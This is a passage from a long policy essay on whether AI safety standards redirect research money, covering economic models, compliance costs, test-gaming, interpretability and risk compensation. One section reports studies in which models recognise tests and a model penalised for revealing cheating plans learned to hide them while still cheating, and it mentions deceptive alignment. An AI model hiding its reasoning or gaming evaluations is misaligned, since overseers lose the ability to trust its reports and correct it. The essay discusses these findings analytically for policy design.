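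| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Added by developer | Added by specialist | Final safety | Total safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.240 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.586 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

The weak floor lowers safety slightly but nearly doubles the money spent on it, because one firm now does all the safety work at a rising cost. Someone who tracked only safety budgets would call the rule a success. The money also moves to a firm that can add filters and tests but usually can't change how the underlying model works.

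If the firms split revenue equally, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the floor. The developer ignores a lower floor, and a higher one raises safety. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the firms bargain over the split once they know the floor. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist's profit falls to zero, but safety still ends at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist will backfire however the firms divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. Weak floors also backfire in simulations where the firms invest in performance as well as safety.

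Floors on both firms work much better. In the last row of the table, each firm earns 0.25, compared with 0.19 without any rule. The firms could not reach this result by agreement, because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by doing less than it promised. With the rule, the developer can believe the promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

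According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. These state laws therefore avoid the mistake in the second row. The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of firm, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models came first.

### What changes with competition

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar supply chain and does not find that weak floors backfire. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then add their own safety training and compete for customers.

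In this model, each agency aims for a certain total, say 100 units. If the provider's training is worth 30 to the agency, the agency adds 70, and if the provider cuts back to 20, the agency adds 80. A floor of 90 changes nothing because the total is already 100, but a floor of 120 raises the total to 120.

Tsoy says Laufer and colleagues get a different result because they use a different cost function and don't model competition and bargaining directly. The cost function matters because, without a rule, their specialist adds the same amount whatever the developer has done, so the product is less safe when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of training costs the same, and the agency makes up for what the developer leaves undone.

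The timing of the bargain seems just as important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix their shares before anyone invests, so the developer gets no reward for saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates after it has invested. An agency that needs to add less training can afford a higher fee, so the provider collects part of the saving. In practice, a weak minimum standard for specialists is probably most dangerous where developers sell access at a fixed price, regardless of how much safety work they leave to the customer.

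The provider in Tsoy's model may still invest too little in training. Its training helps every agency, but it gets only part of the benefit through bargaining. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. The provider invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the amount of text processed, because usage charges make the agencies use the AI model less. A subsidy to the provider could also help, and Tsoy suggests that taxes on the firms involved could fund part of it.

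A minimum safety standard for the provider raises safety in the model until meeting the standard costs more than the provider can earn, at which point the provider leaves the market. If the standard applies to the agencies instead, they may give up the language model. Either outcome would take money away from an opaque method, as Cihon hoped, without providing any for a safer one.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy's model covers common, smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, and it barely applies to the long-term dangers in Cihon's sentence. Neither model lets firms choose a method. In both, safety means more work on the same kind of AI, so the models can show which firm will pay for that work but not whether anyone will look for an alternative.

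### Money spent on proof

Even a rule that binds the right company may mostly create work for auditors and lawyers. In the laboratory example, fixed-price paperwork did not change the split between opaque and transparent research.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives two often-repeated forecasts of what the AI Act will cost, up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 study for the 17%, but EU lawmakers did not settle the text of the Act until 2024. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable".

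The estimated cost of a rule depends on which expenses are attributed to it. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a dispute between the European Commission and Ben Mueller, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation. Mueller's estimate included a quality management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff left it out because they believed most AI companies already had one.

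That system is the subject of EN 18286, the first European standard written for the Act, which national standards bodies published in mid-2026. It sets out how a provider should organise quality management. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) says companies that follow the standard will gain a presumption of conformity with the Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard concerns the organisation, so using an opaque model probably wouldn't stop a provider from meeting it.

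Few studies measure what companies spend on complying with AI rules. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners and found that seven (47%) spent less than 10 hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and the GDPR, but most of their organisations were still at an early stage of preparation.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, a 2023 working paper by Trebbi and Zhang, uses detailed data on American workplaces to estimate how much of each job consists of following government rules in general. It puts the average cost of compliance at only 1.34% to 3.33% of a firm's wages from 2002 to 2014. This excludes work that firms pay outsiders to do, though a Cato Institute summary cites industry surveys in which outside advisers account for less than a tenth of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing. An OECD working paper, *Regulatory compliance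 costs and productivity*, uses a broader measure and finds that the American share rose only from 4.0% in 2012 to 4.2% in 2024.

These sums are tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic spent €400,000 on computing and infrastructure roughly every 15 minutes in early 2026. The cost matters more to a company that is trying to grow. Trebbi and Zhang found that firms with around 500 employees devote a 47% larger share of wages to compliance than the smallest firms, and that the share falls again among the largest. The OECD paper associates rising compliance costs with fewer people working at young firms. If a transparent alternative to deep learning is most likely to come from a new company, compliance costs could hurt that alternative more than they hurt deep learning.

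High costs also tempt companies to look for a way around the rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. A developer might redefine what its system is for so that a stricter category no longer covers it. Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue for banned uses, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Large fines make a developer careful about the letter of the law, and the developer may spend money on finding a favourable reading.

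Proof of safety can still be worth paying for. An audit that can reveal an unsafe system gives the developer a reason to fix it before the auditor arrives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts check developers' safety claims with deep, secure access to non-public information. This would cost more than a review of documents, but a developer could not pass by writing better documents. Cutting administrative costs doesn't redirect research. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims that changes to EU digital rules could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but a company that gets some of this money back has no new reason to spend it on safer methods.

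### Passing the test without being safer

A company can also satisfy a standard by working on the test instead of the product. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and admitted that supervisors had turned to the software after realising they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and sell.

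Like other pollution rules that worked, the emission limit was numerical, and breaking it carried heavy penalties. The test failed because it was so predictable that a computer could recognise it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and the EU introduced road tests in 2017. The fraud shows that a company facing an expensive research problem may find cheating cheaper. It doesn't show that emission rules in general failed to redirect research, since patents on reducing nitrogen oxides rose after governments passed them.

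AI models can learn to behave differently in a test even if nobody programs them to. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Also in 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model in training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide the plan and often kept cheating. A standard that rewards readable reasoning could produce the same result if developers train their models to score well on it.

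A more ordinary problem is that a safety test may measure general capability instead of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of language models' general capability, scored from common tests of knowledge and reasoning, with their results on tests that researchers describe as measures of safety. Scores on popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge rose closely with general capability, but resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) did not. More capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

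A standard that uses the wrong one of these tests would move money in the wrong direction. If a developer can raise its truthfulness score by training a larger neural network, the standard gives it another reason to train one.

A test that correlates with capability can still be useful, because customers benefit from a model that makes fewer false statements, whatever the reason. But a developer would have paid for that improvement anyway, so a standard based on the test adds no funding. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how closely a new safety test follows general capability. In 2025 several of them published MASK, which separates honesty from knowledge by first eliciting a model's belief and then checking whether the model contradicts it under pressure. Larger models had more knowledge but were not more honest. A developer can't count on passing such a test by building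 a larger model, so it would make a better basis for a standard.

### A new hazard in place of the old one

The Montreal Protocol moved research towards substitutes for CFCs. The most successful of these, HFCs, contain no chlorine and hardly harm the ozone layer, but they trap heat. HFC-134a, the substitute that DuPont had wanted, traps about 1,400 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. As air conditioning spread, HFCs became a serious threat to the climate. In 2016 governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment to the Protocol, which commits countries to cut HFC use by at least 80% over about three decades.

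The Montreal Protocol limited chemicals according to how much they damaged ozone. HFCs do almost no damage to ozone, so companies had little reason to pay for research into alternatives that would also do less harm to the climate. An AI standard that scored only explainability could likewise give companies little reason to pay for security research.

Still, the shift to HFCs was an improvement. CFC-12, which HFC-134a often replaced, traps roughly 10,000 times as much heat as carbon dioxide and also destroys ozone. Waiting for a faultless substitute would have done more harm. The treaty's members could also use an existing institution to correct the problem, though this took them 29 years.

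Their correction may also have influenced the value of research. In *Estimating Technological Gains and Losses from Environmental Regulation*, Roger (2025) examined patents that mention the chemicals regulated at Kigali or their substitutes. Companies must pay regular fees to keep a patent, so whether they keep paying roughly indicates what it is worth to them. By comparing these patents with a control group, Roger estimated average gains of up to €40,000 per cohort of patents and no losses. These are gains in the value of existing patents rather than new research budgets, but they fit the pattern Dugoua found under the original treaty.

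### Moving out of reach

Companies can respond to a rule by moving their work elsewhere. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty. When Meta announced this in 2024, Axios reported that its main concern was data protection law rather than the AI Act. Meta also withheld only the product, and did not move any research or cut the developers' budget.

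A European rule can drive away little AI research, because most private AI investment goes to the United States. The EU influences developers almost entirely through access to its customers, so a developer willing to lose them can keep its methods. Still, some evidence suggests that rules can push research abroad. After the GDPR, AI patenting seems to have fallen in the EU overall, and American stem cell scientists relied on foreign partners when their own government restricted funding.

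Work can also move to exempt developers in the same country. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the California and New York laws both define a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research. A large company could in principle leave risky experiments to a small partner. This is difficult at the frontier, because both laws also set a threshold for computing power, which counts computing used for later modifications as well as for the original training. A small company that could afford that much computing would probably need a large one's money.

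World trade rules and multinational companies, however, both favour common standards. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so it still applies to a developer that moves its laboratory to Texas but serves customers in New York.

This works best for faults that show up in the product. A buyer in Brazil can test whether a chatbot leaks personal data, but cannot tell from its answers whether the developer took proper precautions during training. Relocation is therefore a greater danger for standards on research and training than for standards on finished products. A weak standard can also spread through trade as easily as a strong one, and a country that sets a stricter rule may have to justify it.

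### Who writes the standard

Large companies can also shape a standard so that their current methods pass, even without behaving improperly. An engineer who has spent ten years on neural networks will naturally describe good practice in terms that fit neural networks, much as American regulators wrote reactor rules for water-cooled plants.

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes standards for the AI Act. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society.

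These numbers don't prove capture. National standards bodies, not individual members, cast the formal votes in CEN and CENELEC. Some companies on the committee also have opposing interests, since a bank that buys AI may want more transparency than the developer that sells it. A headcount also doesn't show who drafts the text. But drafting takes a lot of unpaid time, which a large company can spare more easily than a charity or a start-up.

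Standards committees have strong reasons to include industry experts, who know which tests are feasible and how engineers might get around them. Much of what these experts know about frontier models is secret. Roberts and Ziosi found that some leading developers have largely stayed out of the committees. Without them, a committee may not understand the most advanced systems. The Orange Book's early drafts required more than engineers could deliver.

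A strict rule can even serve industry's interests. DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it was better placed than most of its competitors to sell a substitute. Today's leading AI developers have no comparable stake in replacing neural networks. They may well support strict rules on security and monitoring, where they are ahead of smaller rivals, but they are unlikely to propose a rule that their own models would fail.

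### Designing against these failures

Each failure suggests a way to write a better standard, though every remedy has a weakness of its own.

| Failure | Design feature | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on the wrong firm | Floors for both developer and specialist, set above current practice | Developers keep much of their current practice secret |
| Money spent on proof | Audits that examine the system itself and can end in a refusal | Deep audits cost more and require trusted auditors |
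| Passing the test | Changing, unannounced tests under realistic conditions, with scores that don't simply follow capability | Developers find it harder to plan for a changing test |
| New hazards | Limits on several kinds of harm at once | Nobody can list every harm in advance |
| Relocation | Duties that apply wherever customers use the model | A model that stays inside the company escapes them |
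| Capture | Paid places for independent experts and open records of who proposed what | Few independent experts know frontier systems well |

Some of these features are already practical. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes ways, ranging from minimalist to comprehensive, for outsiders to check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. A committee could start with the simplest review and require deeper ones as models become more dangerous. That would keep costs down for small companies, whose systems are usually less capable.

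The features can also conflict. A standard that changes often is harder to game and can address new hazards sooner, but research takes years, and a company won't pay for a safer method that the next revision might make worthless. The Montreal Protocol partly solves this by having its members reassess the limits at least every four years. Companies therefore know when the limits might change, and that past changes have usually made them stricter.

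## If research money did shift, would long-term risk fall?

Even if a standard leads developers to move research money away from opaque, insecure and unsafe methods, as Cihon hoped, long-term risk falls only if the new research remains useful for much more capable systems and developers don't use the added safety as a reason to move faster.

### Why today's research might carry over

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, whom Cihon cites for his claim, think it is a mistake to treat present and long-term problems as separate. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, they advise people who worry about the long term to pay attention to current research, and people who work on current problems to use long-term forecasting.

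Research on robustness and transparency could plausibly reduce long-term risk, because today's language models and the image classifiers of ten years ago are both neural networks. An engineer who finds out why a slightly altered picture fools a classifier may learn something that also applies to larger networks. Even if a particular technique becomes obsolete, the people who developed it keep their skills. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* criticises the labels "near-term" and "long-term" as ambiguous and inconsistently used. Interpretability research, for example, fits both, because many researchers study present models out of concern about future ones.

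In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general principle called *differential technological development*, under which society tries to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) restates the principle for governments, philanthropists and companies that fund research. Its main example is low-emission energy, which societies have deliberately advanced ahead of dirtier alternatives. An earlier working paper by Sandbrink and colleagues called the principle "differential technology development".

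Sandbrink and colleagues recommend giving priority to defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine is defensive because it protects people from a dangerous virus without changing the virus. A tool that reveals what a neural network is calculating would be a safety technology because it would make the network safer. A transparent system that did the same job as the network would be a substitute. Cihon's sentence could cover either the tool or the substitute.

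The principle is about the order in which technologies arrive. If, for example, AI able to design a biological weapon arrives in 2030 and adequate safeguards arrive in 2033, people are exposed for three years. Funding that brings the safeguards forward to 2032 reduces this to two years. But if the same research also makes AI more capable, so that the dangerous ability arrives in 2028, the exposure grows to four years.

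Someone therefore has to be able to predict a technology's effects and change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. A standards committee has less evidence for such predictions, since it usually judges a method by the faults of existing systems.

### What interpretability can assure

Interpretability is a good test of whether funding transparency research improves safety. It accounts for more than a quarter of the safety papers in the three-conference count, and researchers have had several years to show what it can do.

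Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They see uses in monitoring models, editing their stored knowledge and steering their behaviour. But they consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the important failures that ordinary testing misses. One such failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal.

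Part of the difficulty is that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many simpler features, such as one for a particular city. By mid-2024, this worked on models with billions of parameters, the numbers that a network learns. However, the autoencoder may find the same feature twice or merge one feature into another. Two autoencoders that start from different random numbers can also find different features in the same model.

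That last problem matters a great deal for a standard, because two auditors could examine the same model with the same approved method and reach different explanations. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence among the risks of interpretability. A regulator might approve a dangerous model because an incomplete explanation looked reassuring, and the money spent on transparency would then have made things worse.

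The people who build these tools have lowered their ambitions. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific safety problems and checking progress on test tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested, in which a simple method that adjusts the model's internal activity directly had worked better than more complicated ones.

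Nanda still thinks partial understanding is valuable. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he says developers might muddle through if they could identify 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and used other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, those figures would leave about a fifth of the model's thinking unseen. He also says, as quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he sees no realistic way to get the "robust guarantees" that some people want.

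Research on transparency has so far produced useful ways to look for problems in a model, but no proof that a model has none. A standard could reasonably require developers to use these tools as one check among several, but it could not yet treat a readable explanation as evidence that a powerful model is safe.

The tools may also stop working when AI changes. Barez and colleagues say it is an open question whether the methods scale and whether they transfer beyond transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A developer that passed a transparency test with one type of network might have to start again with the type that replaces it.

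Cihon's idea fits better with research on training networks to be readable from the start, for example by forcing most of the connections between neurons to zero. If that worked for the most capable systems, developers could move away from opaque methods without giving up deep learning.

### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Some safety research, such as training with human feedback, also makes AI more useful, so funding it can speed up development of the next, more dangerous model.

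*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) mathematically models a fund for safety research whose projects may also advance general capability. The model scores the funded projects from 0 to 1 by how closely their results follow general capability, much as researchers have scored safety benchmarks. At 0, the fund improves only safety. As the score approaches 1, the fund becomes worse than doing nothing, because it mainly speeds up the AGI race. The result is theoretical, but it gives grant-makers a reason to check each project's effect on capability.

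According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), some techniques that make AI obey its users may also increase the risk that one of those users causes a catastrophe with it. The article suggests that researchers look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving users such fine control, and that they assess in their papers how others could misuse a technique. It does not recommend abandoning alignment research.

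Faster progress also gives safety researchers less time. They often need the latest models, both to study and to use as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace each generation twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to learn from it. AI assistants may not make up the lost time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says they could accelerate both safety and capability research, but perhaps safety less, because progress on safety is harder to measure.

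However, useful safety research could lead to more safety research by making developers more powerful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer for whom each further gain in capability is worth less than the one before. As this developer becomes more powerful, it spends more on safety because it gives up less by doing so. Redwood Research thinks the effect is weaker in practice, because advances spread to competitors and the developer doesn't keep its lead.

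### When developers trade safety for performance

A safety discovery can fail to reduce risk even if it works perfectly and adds nothing to capability, because people may respond by taking more risks. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and competition makes it stronger.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of this behaviour by Robert Trager and four colleagues. In the model, a company that accepts a greater chance of disaster can build a more capable system and is more likely to beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also reduces the extra risk a company takes on by increasing performance.

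Suppose a company accepts a 10% chance of disaster to reach a performance level of 100. A research breakthrough cuts the chance to 5% at that level. The company may then raise performance to 120, where the chance is 10% again, because its rivals will do the same. If it does, the research will have improved the product without reducing the risk.

The result depends on whether companies can still increase performance at a reasonable cost. If a performance of 100 is already the most they can practically achieve, they stay there and the risk falls to 5%. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies have already pushed performance as far as they can. More careful companies have held some performance back, so a small safety breakthrough may only encourage them to increase it. A large enough breakthrough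 still helps, because they eventually reach the limit too.

Risk can even end up higher than before the breakthrough, but only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. However, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the limit on performance, which would bring back some of the risk compensation.

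The effect on risk also depends on who gets the new technology. In some versions of the model, risk falls if only the leading company becomes safer. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for responsible developers do not reliably improve safety when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

Unlike a research grant, a standard can stop companies from trading all of the added safety for performance, if it sets a maximum chance of disaster and somebody can enforce it. A standard that only moves research money leaves companies free to make that trade.

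### A hypothetical calculation

Invented numbers can show how the same increase in safety funding lowers risk in one case and raises it in another. Suppose a developer will reach a dangerous level of capability in four years. With no safety research, the chance of catastrophe at that point is 40%, and every $4 billion of useful safety research done beforehand cuts the chance in half:

Risk = 40% × ½^(R × T / 4)

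R is useful safety research, in billions of dollars a year, and T is the number of years until the dangerous level. The developer doubles its safety budget from $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

| What happens | R | T | Total useful research | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget stays at $1 billion | 1 | 4 | $4 billion | 20% |
| Budget doubles, same pace | 2 | 4 | $8 billion | 10% |
| Budget doubles with money from capability research, which slows down | 2 | 5 | $10 billion | 7% |
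| Budget doubles, but safer models speed up development | 2 | 3 | $6 billion | 14% |
| Budget doubles, but the extra money only makes products more useful and speeds up development | 1 | 3 | $3 billion | 24% |

The safety budget is the same in the last four rows. Risk falls as long as useful research grows by a larger factor than the available time shrinks. If all of the extra money is useful, risk rises only if development becomes more than twice as fast, but if none of it is useful, any acceleration raises the risk. Cihon's phrase "shifts funding away" implies the slower pace in the third row as well as an increase in safety research.

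The formula leaves out competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says they are illustrations, not estimates.

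In the model, if all three companies have to raise their safety share to 25%, they also raise capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 53.6%, because they learn more about safety along the way. It would fall to 4.1% if a common rule also set how much computing went into capability research. The model probably exaggerates the shift to capability research, because its companies gain nothing from serving customers and so give up all the computing they use for that.

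The benefit of slowing down also depends on safety research. In Gan's model, a slower pace reduces risk only because the companies use the extra months to learn. If they learned nothing, they would spend longer running dangerous systems.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but, like most AI safety standards, doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan thinks the audits could lower risk by increasing safety effort, but expects the companies to race as hard as before.

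### How much is at stake

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American agencies put on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Jones counts only people alive today.

Jones's main example assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in a single event ten years from now. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that part. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1% of them, mostly because the risk is tiny or spending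 hardly reduces it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is close to the total private investment in AI worldwide in 2025.

The percentages in the March 2025 draft look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values a life, at the time of the danger, at roughly 120 years of output per person, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years of GDP. The model appears to include only one year of costs but ten years of benefits. With the full cost included, each dollar would return less than half its value under the assumptions of his main example.

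His value of a life still supports a more modest conclusion, that a $10 billion research programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three in a million. But if the programme hastened dangerous AI and raised the chance by the same amount, it would do at least $10 billion worth of harm. Whether the research lowers or raises the risk therefore matters more than the exact size of the budget.

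Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead regardless and that safety spending never increases the risk, so we can't use his work to judge whether shifting research money would raise or lower it. He also asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Because such a tax would make capability research more expensive while funding safety, it would come closer to the third row of the table than a grant or a paperwork standard would.
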